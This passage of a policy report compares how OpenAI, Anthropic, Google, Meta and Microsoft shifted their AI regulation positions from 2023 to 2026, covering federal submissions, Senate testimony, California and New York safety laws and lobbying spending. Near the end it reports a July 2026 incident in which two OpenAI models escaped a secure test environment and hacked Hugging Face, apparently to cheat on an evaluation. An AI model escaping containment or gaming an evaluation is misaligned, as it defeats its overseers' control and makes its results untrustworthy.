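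Google also wanted other countries to accept security tests by a company's home government in place of their own. An American company selling in Europe would then be tested only in America, where Google wanted testing to remain voluntary. Since Google had named no duty in 2023, its scores cannot show whether its position changed, but its tone was less guarded. It complained that policymakers had long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI, and welcomed the change under Trump.

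Microsoft's submission supported NIST and stronger protection against fraud, according to a summary in Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI Action Plan* reports that Meta urged the government to resist pressure to restrict open models. The drop in Meta's score from 1 to 0 means little, because the earlier score is based on a pledge about testing and the later one on a submission about open models.

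### State law, liability, chip exports and copyright

NTIA's 2023 request was about accountability, so the firms had little reason to discuss chip exports or copyright in their replies. In 2025 both subjects were prominent, along with state law.

| Firm | State law | Liability | Chip exports | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Override laws on frontier model security for firms in its partnership | Protection for the same firms | Fewer limits for friendly countries | Training on copyrighted works is fair use |
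| Google | Override laws that affect frontier models | None for developers when customers misuse a model | Fewer burdens on US cloud companies | Fair use and exceptions for data mining |
| Anthropic | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Tighter limits | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft | No approval requirements | None reported | No caps for partner countries, but secure data centres | A balance between creators and AI developers |
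| Meta | Warned that differing rules raise costs | None reported | No controls on open models | An executive order declaring training fair use |

OpenAI wanted Congress to override laws such as SB 1047, the California bill it had opposed the previous August. It cited 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and called them a "patchwork" that could make America lose its lead. Google asked for a single national framework for frontier models but did not specify any duties it should contain. According to Axios, TechNet, a technology lobbying group, proposed a moratorium on state laws about frontier model development until national standards existed. Congress soon debated the idea.

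If federal law had overridden state rules under OpenAI's 2023 plan, the federal agency licensing frontier models could have imposed its own requirements in their place. Under the 2025 plan, companies would escape state rules by joining a federal scheme with no compulsory duties.

Google argued that whoever controls a step should be liable for it. If a hospital builds a diagnostic tool on Google's model, the hospital can see the patients and check the tool's advice, and Google cannot. The principle gives Google less protection when someone gets dangerous instructions directly from its own chatbot, because Google then controls both the model and the service. But Google also wrote that developers should not bear responsibility for misuse by "customers or end users", which would seem to protect it in that case too. In 2023 Anthropic had likewise warned against holding developers liable for every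 harm, though it also wanted compulsory tests.

Chip exports divided the firms more sharply. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Fewer than 20 countries, the top tier, could import unlimited American AI chips. Most others faced caps, and China could not buy the most advanced chips. Meyer reported that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries in the top tier.

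Anthropic asked for stricter limits on chip exports. The rule let a buyer in a capped country order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review, and the order did not count towards the country's cap. Ten such buyers could therefore obtain about 17,000 chips without a review. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold to make smuggling harder. It also wanted to stop sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that earlier controls did not cover.

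Anthropic had asked the Trump administration for stricter controls, but by May Trump planned to rescind the rule. The request is some evidence that Anthropic believed in the controls. But they would also have held back its Chinese competitors, and unlike Google and Microsoft, Anthropic had no cloud business abroad to lose.

The firms' requests on copyright are weaker evidence of their views on safety, since AI companies would want protection from lawsuits under any government. OpenAI tied even this request to China, arguing that if Chinese developers could train on everything and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer called it absurd to think that paying for data would immediately lose America the race.

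### Altman and Smith on approval before release

Sam Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Commerce Committee, chaired by the Republican Ted Cruz. Cruz opened the hearing by attacking Biden's order for preparing the way for audits and risk assessments, and said that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. Later he asked the witnesses how harmful a "heavy handed prior approval" process like Europe's would be. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied, according to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, agreed, and warned that such requirements "would really slow innovation in the country". Two years earlier, OpenAI and Microsoft had both asked for licensing, which is a form of prior approval.

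Altman gave several reasons at the hearing. He said rules that restrict an AI company's computing power, algorithms or data could leave it with a worse product than a foreign rival's. Customers would then choose the rival, and America would lose the influence that comes from the world using its technology. He was also nervous about governments setting standards before the industry had worked out what they should be. He said the long process in the EU often delayed OpenAI's product launches there.

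When Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, asked Altman whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said no and that "some policy is good". But he added that he had become "more afraid that it could go too far" as he learned how the world works. Asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards, the other witnesses, Smith and the heads of two chip and computing companies, said yes, while Altman thought NIST could be helpful but was not needed.

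His reasons are sensible objections to a licence, but they do less to explain why he changed his mind. AI companies already needed chips and data in 2023, and anyone could have foreseen then that approval would take time. Europe's delays and DeepSeek's progress were newer.

In 2023 Sam Altman wanted licences for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he thought might be a long way off. In March 2025 OpenAI told OSTP that America's AI sector was approaching AGI. That should have strengthened the case for licences, but the company no longer asked for them.

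Altman did not distinguish between a heavy-handed European system and a licence for a handful of models, though a defender could argue that the two differ and that Cruz asked about the first.

If Altman was adapting to his audience, he was responding to a change of mood in both parties as well as to a new president, not just pleasing Republicans. In 2023 senators of both parties had supported a new agency. At the hearing, Schatz said he knew of nobody, even on the Democratic side of the committee, who was proposing European-style approval.

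### From safety to security and competition

The firms' vocabulary changed along with their requests. Platformer found the word "safety" once in Google's submission and nowhere in Meta's. The word appears three times in OpenAI's (Platformer counted one), once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice in a passage about promoting American interests abroad. It appears in the body of Anthropic's submission only in the names of government institutes.

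Much of the change in Anthropic's position was in wording. Dario Amodei based his 2023 testimony on the danger that AI would help people make biological weapons, and he wanted NIST to oversee "safety tests". In 2025 the company again warned about biological weapons and wanted NIST to develop "national security evaluations", which could involve the same laboratory exercises as the safety tests.

The new label is narrower, however, and leaves out harms such as dangerous medical advice, which would matter to a regulator concerned with safety in general. The fear of people losing control of AI was now expressed only indirectly, in a request that officials study which security measures would ensure "sufficient control" over highly autonomous models.

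In 2023 Altman wanted tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, but in 2025 the main threat in OpenAI's submission was that the Chinese Communist Party would overtake America by 2030. The company still mentioned the risk that frontier models could worsen cyberattacks and help with biological and nuclear weapons, but it wanted the government to help companies manage these risks by sharing tools and intelligence. Focusing on the threat from China rather than from the models themselves usually supports letting American AI companies move faster instead of regulating them.

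Firms can also cite the Chinese threat to argue for regulation. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of the questions it was asked about making biological weapons, even when the intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic concluded that the government needed to be able to test any powerful model quickly, whether foreign or American.

Meta made the same request as before but changed its argument. In its 2024 comment to Biden's Commerce Department, Meta stressed American leadership but also predicted that open models would help developing countries meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. In 2025 it described open models as essential to winning "the AI race against China". As Platformer pointed out, both Meta and OpenAI used DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became widely known.

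In early March 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed from its website the voluntary commitments it made to the Biden White House in 2023. Anthropic responded that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section showing how its work matched them. The timing still made the removal look like an effort to avoid association with Biden.

### OpenAI's October submission

In September 2025 OSTP again asked for comments, this time on priorities for "regulatory reform" that would promote AI innovation and adoption (OSTP, 2025). OpenAI replied on 27 October, the deadline, and wrote mostly about electricity. In the submission, Lehane (2025) urged the government to aim for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, noting that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51.

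OpenAI also returned to its bargain over state law. By then the administration had turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI wanted Congress to exempt companies that worked with CAISI from state laws on the safety and security of frontier models. If a state required developers to publish their safety plans, for example, only companies that had not partnered with CAISI would have to comply.

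Partnership would be voluntary, but most developers would probably want the exemption. Any public benefit would depend on what CAISI received in return. OpenAI did not propose a minimum, so a company that submitted one model for a short test might earn the same exemption as a company that submitted all its models.

The October submission was somewhat more accommodating than the March one. OpenAI now called the states useful "laboratories for democracy" on subjects such as child safety and AI education, and objected only to their making rules about national security. It also described the kind of federal regulation it would prefer, if there had to be any:

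- Rules should set objectives and leave the design to companies.
- Accredited assessors should check compliance, and companies that follow recognised standards should have legal protection.
- Rules should come up for periodic review and have sunset clauses, which make them expire unless lawmakers renew them.

Accredited assessment could amount to mandatory testing, but OpenAI was describing good regulation in general and did not ask the government to require testing. It also wrote that federal regulations "should not outpace consensus-based standards", which industry helps write. The score remains 1. A sunset clause would give the companies another chance to oppose a rule, perhaps before a Congress with a different majority.

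### Allowing for the different questions

Some of these differences may come from the questions the agencies asked. NTIA mentioned licensing by name in 2023, whereas OSTP asked for priorities, which gave companies a reason to leave out policies that mattered less to them. Anthropic's silence about registering training runs is therefore weak evidence that it had abandoned the idea.

The different questions do not explain OpenAI's change. Anthropic asked for compulsory testing in a ten-page reply to the same request, so the format did not prevent it. OpenAI wrote fifteen pages and put regulation first among its proposals, but it omitted the licence and proposed a voluntary scheme and relief from state rules on the same models. Altman's testimony is stronger evidence because it concerned what he had asked for in 2023. Cruz asked him a leading question, whereas John Kennedy had let him choose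 his own rules in 2023. But Altman defended his answer at length, and he later raised Europe's approval process himself when another senator asked what had gone wrong there.

The evidence on Microsoft is weaker. Smith's remark is enough to show that the company had stopped publicly supporting licences, but it was a single sentence agreeing with other witnesses. Microsoft might still have accepted mandatory tests. Anthropic's two texts show that it added a condition but still wanted compulsory testing. Google's preference for industry regulators is also well supported, because it told both administrations the same thing.

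OpenAI already seemed to be putting less weight on licensing in early 2024, before Trump's return. The election and DeepSeek may have moved the company further in that direction.

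## State safety laws, 2024 to 2026: positions where the governing party stayed the same

California had a Democratic governor and legislature from 2024 to 2026, while the presidency passed from Biden to Trump. State senator Scott Wiener wrote frontier AI safety bills in both 2024 and 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom decided whether to sign each one. A firm that adjusts its positions to please the governing party therefore had little reason to change its position in California between the two bills. If its position changed anyway, the cause was probably differences between the bills, changes in the technology or events in Washington.

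The comparison is flawed because a new federal government also changes firms' chances of escaping state laws through federal preemption. In a hypothetical example, complying with a California bill would cost a company $50 million. If Congress has a 10 percent chance of overriding the bill before it takes effect, the expected cost is $45 million. If a friendlier federal government raises that chance to 60 percent, the expected cost falls to $20 million. The company might then stop fighting the bill because it expects to escape it, or fight harder because delay has become more valuable. Either way, its behaviour in California would change even though its convictions and the state's government had not.

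The two bills also differed a great deal, so a firm could oppose one and accept the other without changing its mind.

### What the two California bills required

The table compares SB 1047, as the legislature passed it in August 2024, with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The details come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and an analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

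| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | More than 10^26 computing operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Testing | Assess each model before release and keep records that let outsiders repeat the tests | Explain whether and how the company assesses catastrophic risk, and summarise the results |
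| Release | Banned if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million |
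| Strength | 3 | 2 |

SB 1047 would not have required developers to get permission before a release, so it falls short of a 4. The developer would have judged whether a risk was unreasonable, and the state's attorney general could have sued if he disagreed. For a developer above the main threshold of $100 million in computing costs, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

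SB 53, Wiener's second bill, sets no standard for a safety plan. It requires a company to follow whatever plan it publishes, so a company can comply by publishing a modest plan and carrying it out. An earlier version of the bill was stronger. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new profession of AI auditing time to grow. By September legislators had removed the audits, reduced the $10 million maximum fine and made companies' assessments of internally used models confidential.

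### The letters of August 2024

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, under President Biden and eleven weeks before the election. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government, not from "a patchwork of state laws". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that biological and nuclear risks were matters for federal agencies with security expertise, and that states would compete with them for the few people who had it. He also warned that engineers and companies might leave California. He said states could still legislate on deepfakes or bias in hiring.

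Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly right, because Kwon objected to state bodies enforcing the safety plans but not to the plans themselves. SB 1047 already did not apply where federal law preempted it, and it required developers to consider guidance from federal agencies.

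OpenAI was probably not preparing for a Trump victory when it opposed the bill. In the company's letter, Kwon praised Biden's executive order and cited it as evidence that Washington was dealing with the problem, although the Republican platform adopted in July had promised to repeal the order. He also quoted two California Democrats in Congress who opposed the bill, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had published Lofgren's letter to Wiener two weeks earlier. OpenAI was therefore siding with some powerful Democrats against others, so its opposition doesn't show that it was either loyal to the governing party or defying it.

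Kwon's support for Biden's order scores a 2. OpenAI's 2023 request for licences scores a 4 and its March 2025 proposal for a voluntary partnership scores a 1, so most of the company's movement down the scale came before the presidency changed hands. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed one of Kwon's reasons for thinking a state law unnecessary, but OpenAI did not become more favourable to state laws.

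Anthropic wrote to Newsom on the same day that OpenAI wrote to Wiener. Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. It had earlier offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and they had adopted many of its amendments. Its main objection had been to what it called pre-harm enforcement, in which a state punishes a company for poor precautions before any harm has occurred. Anthropic thought the science was too new for officials to prescribe precautions, so it preferred to let companies choose their own, publish them truthfully and face greater liability if a weak plan led to a disaster.

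Anthropic's alternative relies on liability, which deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and a catastrophe could cost much more. Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, accepted that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. He preferred federal rules in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time.

Anthropic's conduct can be read two ways. Its amendments made the bill less demanding for companies like itself, and its letter did not clearly endorse the bill. But the bill still required audits and banned dangerous releases, and Anthropic told the governor that companies like itself could manage the burden. No other frontier firm wrote anything as favourable.

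The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and Microsoft all sent lawmakers letters against the bill. Google predicted that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", since nobody had agreed on benchmarks for the tests the bill required. He also thought it unrealistic to hold the publishers of open models to such duties. Wiener answered that the bill did not cover start-ups or ban open-source models.

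Elon Musk backed SB 1047 in a post on 26 August, saying it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill because of the risk to the public (Fortune, 2024). Musk had endorsed Trump that July, so he was asking for binding rules while supporting a candidate whose party had promised to repeal Biden's. This suggests that he backed the bill out of conviction. He may also have had a self-interested motive, because the law would have burdened OpenAI, which he was suing, although it would have burdened his own younger company too.

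Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost, when smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions (Newsom, 2024). He did not accept that only the federal government should regulate frontier safety. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did nothing.

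### SB 53 and the same firms a year later

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and also the less strict SB 53, which suggests that strictness was not its only objection. On 11 August 2025 its head of global affairs wrote to Newsom. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and had committed to working with CAISI, the federal testing body, so under the proposal it would have satisfied California without doing anything new.

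Lehane's proposal would have let companies choose between the European code and a federal agreement. The code contains real disclosure duties, but he set no minimum for what the federal agreement had to contain. The proposal scores a 1 because the weaker option would have been enough.

When OpenAI (2025) introduced the letter on its website, it warned that some 1,000 state bills could create a patchwork of rules. Most of those bills dealt with uses of AI such as deepfakes and government services, not with catastrophic risks from frontier models, and no state yet had a law on those risks.

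*Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) described the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with OpenAI and Meta. After losing, Meta called the law a positive step, and OpenAI welcomed its provision for harmonising with federal rules. That provision lets a state office designate federal rules that companies can follow instead of the law's own incident-reporting requirements, which is a small part of what OpenAI's Lehane had requested.

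Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after legislators published the version without audits. Anthropic still preferred federal rules to a patchwork, but wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules, but it did not ask legislators to restore the audits.

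Wiener was grateful for Anthropic's endorsement. KQED quoted him as saying that it could be hard to tell where AI companies would stand on safety, but "Never Anthropic". His praise was generous, given how many changes Anthropic had requested to his 2024 bill. The endorsement did not require Anthropic to change its business, since the company acknowledged that the law would formalise what it and several rivals already did. In December, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply.

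In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for the surge of state regulation. Amodei replied with a statement that stressed how often Anthropic agreed with the administration, but he did not withdraw his support for SB 53.

The state's governing party stayed the same over these two years, and the firms' positions were broadly unchanged. OpenAI and Meta opposed both bills, while Anthropic gave qualified support to the stricter bill and full support to the weaker one. OpenAI's opposition to the weaker bill is harder to explain. Either it objected to any state law on frontier models, or the new government in Washington had given it hope of something better.

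### How New York's RAISE Act changed

Democrats also controlled New York. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, on condition that the legislature amend it early in 2026.

| | As passed in June 2025 | After Hochul's amendments |
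|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Dangerous models | Banned release if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Main duty | Write a safety plan, follow it and publish a version | Publish and follow a plan, much as in California |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
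| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Strength | 3 | 2 |

Hochul had first proposed replacing most of the bill's text with California's. The sponsors kept the shorter deadline for incident reports and gained the new office. Technology trade groups, venture capital investors and the AI Alliance, an association whose members include Meta, had lobbied against the June version.

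Anthropic did not endorse the June version. Co-founder Jack Clark called it too broad and worried that small companies could face multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations. Gounardes replied that the bill did not apply to small companies. When Hochul signed the amended act, Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it and asked Congress for a national law.

OpenAI welcomed the second state's frontier safety law only months after opposing the first, SB 53. The two laws were nearly the same, so complying with the second would add little to the cost of complying with the first. The shift makes sense if OpenAI mainly dislikes having to satisfy different rules, but it makes equal sense if OpenAI saw the stricter version of the second law fail and was happy to praise the weaker one that passed.

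### The moratorium and the executive order

While the states debated these bills, Republicans in Congress tried to block such laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without adding federal safety rules to replace them. To satisfy the Senate's budget procedures, senators turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. A compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

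The firms took different positions before the vote. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging senators to keep the ban. Sam Altman had been vaguer at the Senate hearing in May. He said he found it hard to imagine complying with fifty sets of rules. When Ted Cruz raised a ten-year "learning period", Altman said he was unsure what it meant but liked the idea of one light-touch federal approach.

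Amodei opposed the moratorium in a New York Times article on 5 June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might transform the world within two years. He objected to removing state laws before anything replaced them. He proposed a federal standard that would require frontier developers to publish their testing policies, and accepted that it could then override state laws.

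Amodei's attack on part of the president's main domestic bill is better evidence of sincerity than endorsing SB 53, because it was riskier. He made it four weeks before the vote, when nobody knew that 99 senators would agree with him. But in exchange for giving up state laws, he asked only for a duty to publish testing policies. That scores a 2, lower than the compulsory tests he had requested from the Senate in 2023.

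After a second attempt in Congress failed that autumn, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state's law, so the order worked indirectly:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose some broadband funding.
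- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.
- White House officials were to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws but spare some subjects, including child safety.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. The order made it more likely that a court would strike down such laws, but it did not repeal them, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 as planned.

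Under the executive order, Google, Meta and Microsoft stood to get much of what their lobbyists had sought from the Senate. The order also partly met OpenAI's March request for an override of state laws, but without the federal testing partnership OpenAI had offered in return. It was harder to reconcile with Anthropic's stated position. Amodei would have accepted an override once a federal transparency standard existed, but the order began action against state laws while a federal standard was still only an idea.

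xAI went to court on its own account. In the last days of December 2025 it sued California over a separate law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of the data they train on. The suit concerns trade secrets more than safety. Still, it sits uneasily with Musk's support for SB 1047, which would have demanded far more of xAI than a summary.

### OpenAI asks California for more

On 21 August 2026, two years after Kwon's letter, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These duties go beyond disclosure but do not include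 compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities, so the request falls between a 2 and a 3.

OpenAI could point to an incident in July, when two of its models escaped from a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. SB 53 mostly governs what companies publish about such risks. Its incident reports generally concern cases that cause injury or damage, so they may not cover a model that misbehaves during an internal test.

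In August 2025 OpenAI was trying to avoid the law that it wanted to extend in August 2026, although the governing parties in California and the federal government had not changed. This comparison best isolates the effect of changed circumstances, and OpenAI's move came within weeks of an event that the company could name. However, the Trump administration had also begun to favour more oversight by then, which weakens the inference that changed circumstances explain the move.

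Commercial interest may also have contributed. OpenAI acknowledged that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it would benefit if its competitors had to adopt similar ones. Darren Kimura, the head of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could protect established developers from competition. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier about the cost of compliance for small companies, and critics had raised much the same objection as Kimura to licensing in 2023.

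The present law would give OpenAI only a small advantage over competitors, because its strictest requirements apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. OpenAI's rivals of that size include Google and Meta, which can afford monitoring. Kimura's concern becomes serious only if California later extends the rules to smaller developers. He also thought the protections might be necessary even if they gave OpenAI an advantage.

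In September OpenAI went further and supported four California bills, listed in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The bills would create a framework for independent safety assessments, set standards for AI auditors, protect children who use companion chatbots, and require AI models to follow federal screening standards against biological threats. Newsom signed the first two, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI also urged Congress that day to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements.

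The provisions of SB 813 and AB 1405 that Xinhua reported regulate AI auditors. The state will set criteria for organisations that verify AI systems, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits that state law covers. A CBS News headline described the laws as requiring independent audits, but these provisions do not, so OpenAI could support both laws without accepting a new duty to have its models audited. The laws would still make a later audit requirement easier to enforce, because they address the shortage of qualified auditors. Legislators had postponed the audits in SB 53 until 2030 because of that shortage, and later dropped them.

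The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, opposed both bills. It argued that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which might fragment regulation further. OpenAI had made much the same argument against SB 1047 and SB 53.

A company can also support a bill publicly while trying to change it privately. OpenAI (2026) told Newsom on 28 August that it "strongly supports" SB 1119, the chatbot bill. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*, citing Politico, reported that Altman had tried to speak to the governor to influence the bill in the week before it passed. Any changes he sought would be better evidence of OpenAI's position than the letter.

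### Too strict, or too many?

The patchwork argument has some merit. Two states may define the same incident differently or require the same facts in different forms, and lawyers must spend time on each difference. Developers also usually release one model nationwide, so a state that bans a release in effect blocks it for the whole country. But companies can often satisfy differing disclosure rules by following the strictest. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, as New York requires, will also meet California's normal deadline of 15 days.

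Trade groups were making this argument before any state had a frontier safety law. In March 2024, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047 partly because it would add to an "already-fragmenting" set of AI rules (CalChamber, 2024). Companies that dislike regulation also have a reason to make this argument, because asking for one good law sounds better than asking for none.

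The two objections lead to different predictions, but only for some proposals.

| Proposal | A firm that objects only to having many rules | A firm that objects only to strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Override state laws and put nothing in their place | Supports it | Supports it |
| Override state laws with weak federal rules | Supports it | Supports it |
| Override state laws with strict federal rules | Supports it | Opposes it |
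| Add stricter rules in one state | Opposes it | Opposes it |

Support for the moratorium, or for a voluntary federal scheme that replaces state law, is therefore weak evidence of whether a firm objects to state regulation or to strict rules. Only its position on strict federal rules that override state law would separate the two objections, and no such bill came to a vote in 2024 or 2025. The next best evidence is what the firms volunteered. One useful test is whether each objection to a state bill would still apply if Congress passed the same text.

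Meta's objections to SB 1047 would also apply to a federal version of the bill. If no benchmarks existed for the tests SB 1047 required, a federal version would have had the same defect, and it would have burdened open models just as much. Google also seems likely to object to federal rules, since it told the Trump administration in 2025 that it opposed broad disclosure requirements and wanted tests of frontier models to be voluntary. For both firms, the number of separate state rules seems to be a secondary complaint.

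Almost none of Kwon's objections to SB 1047 in 2024 would have applied if Congress had passed the same bill. But OpenAI did not ask Congress to do so. The federal bills that Kwon said it supported would have established the government's AI Safety Institute in law, widened access to research computing and funded AI education. In 2025 OpenAI offered a voluntary partnership in exchange for relief from state laws, and Altman called prior approval disastrous. By then OpenAI appeared to object to strict rules as well as to having many different sets of rules.

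In 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules and asked California to go further alone. The first request is inconsistent with opposing strict rules and the second with opposing rules that vary by state, so OpenAI fits neither column. Most likely, the Hugging Face incident, or the politics around it, had come to matter more to the company than either objection.

Anthropic partly agreed with both complaints. It preferred one federal standard and had worked to make SB 1047 less prescriptive. A firm in either column would have supported the moratorium, but Anthropic opposed it because it wanted some law in force in the meantime.

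## Lobbying filings and election money, 2023 to 2026

The firms' letters and testimony cost little to produce. Lobbyists and election campaigns cost far more, so the firms' spending on them is a useful check on their stated positions.

### How much the firms spent on lobbying

The table shows the companies' reported federal lobbying spending in millions of dollars. A dash marks a period with no comparable figure, and xAI is left out because there are no comparable figures for it.

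| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | October to December 2025 | Latest quarter in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 (last quarter only) | 1.76 | 2.99 | 0.89 | 1.2 (second) |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 0.72 | 3.13 | 0.84 | 2.0 (second) |
| Google | – | – | 13.10 | 3.4 | – |
| Meta | – | – | 26.29 | 6.5 | 5.9 (third) |
| Microsoft | – | – | 9.36 | 2.4 | – |

LegiList and Ithildin, two unofficial compilations, supply the 2024 and 2025 figures for Anthropic and OpenAI. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives the large companies' 2025 totals and notes that Meta spent more on lobbying that year than any other company in any industry. Meta's spending has since been flat, at $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 compared with $5.8 million a year earlier (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

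OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO.

Some published totals are higher. Ithildin gives a total of $6.95 million for OpenAI from late 2023 to 2025. It adds the income of three outside lobbying firms to the $5.01 million in OpenAI's own reports. But a company's report should already include its payments to outside lobbyists, so Ithildin probably counted about $1.9 million twice.

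AI accounts for only part of what Google, Meta and Microsoft spend on lobbying. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta also lobbied on misinformation, radio spectrum, digital trade, children's online safety and the liability of internet platforms (Axios, 2025). Companies report a single sum and do not have to break it down by subject. The lobbying tracker Congress.wiki divides each filing's total equally among its issues. If Meta's $5.8 million for that quarter were divided equally among AI and these five other subjects, AI's share would be just under $1 million, about as much as Anthropic's total of $920,000.

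An equal split is arbitrary and may understate how much the large firms spend on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

### Anthropic's filings as an example

Anthropic's lobbying reports for the first two quarters of 2026 illustrate what a filing discloses. The figures below, except for spending, come from the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for each quarter.

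| | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1.56 million | Nearly $2 million |
| General issue codes | Computers, science, defence | The same three, plus health, consumer safety, energy and labour |
| Numbered bills | 3 | 12 |
| Offices contacted | House, Senate, White House | The same, plus the Commerce and Treasury departments |
| Lobbyists | 7 | The same 7 |
| Subjects in only one report | User wellbeing, permits for infrastructure | Cybersecurity, AI oversight |

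The number of bills quadrupled in one quarter. The nine new ones include two on military AI, two on AI and jobs, and the GUARD Act, which concerns AI and children. Both reports also mention the Pentagon's purchasing and the terms "supply chain risk" and "acceptable use policy", which come from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the limits Anthropic sets on military use of its models.

Export controls appear in both reports. Anthropic still listed the Biden administration's rule on chip exports more than a year after Trump planned to rescind it. That fits its March 2025 request for tighter limits and suggests that its interest in the subject outlasted one consultation.

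Like all federal lobbying reports, these two leave out what the company wanted from each bill. They also often leave unclear which part of a bill interested Anthropic. For example, the entry for the GUARD Act reads "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", which narrows it down little because the bill is about AI.

### Which issues changed after January 2025

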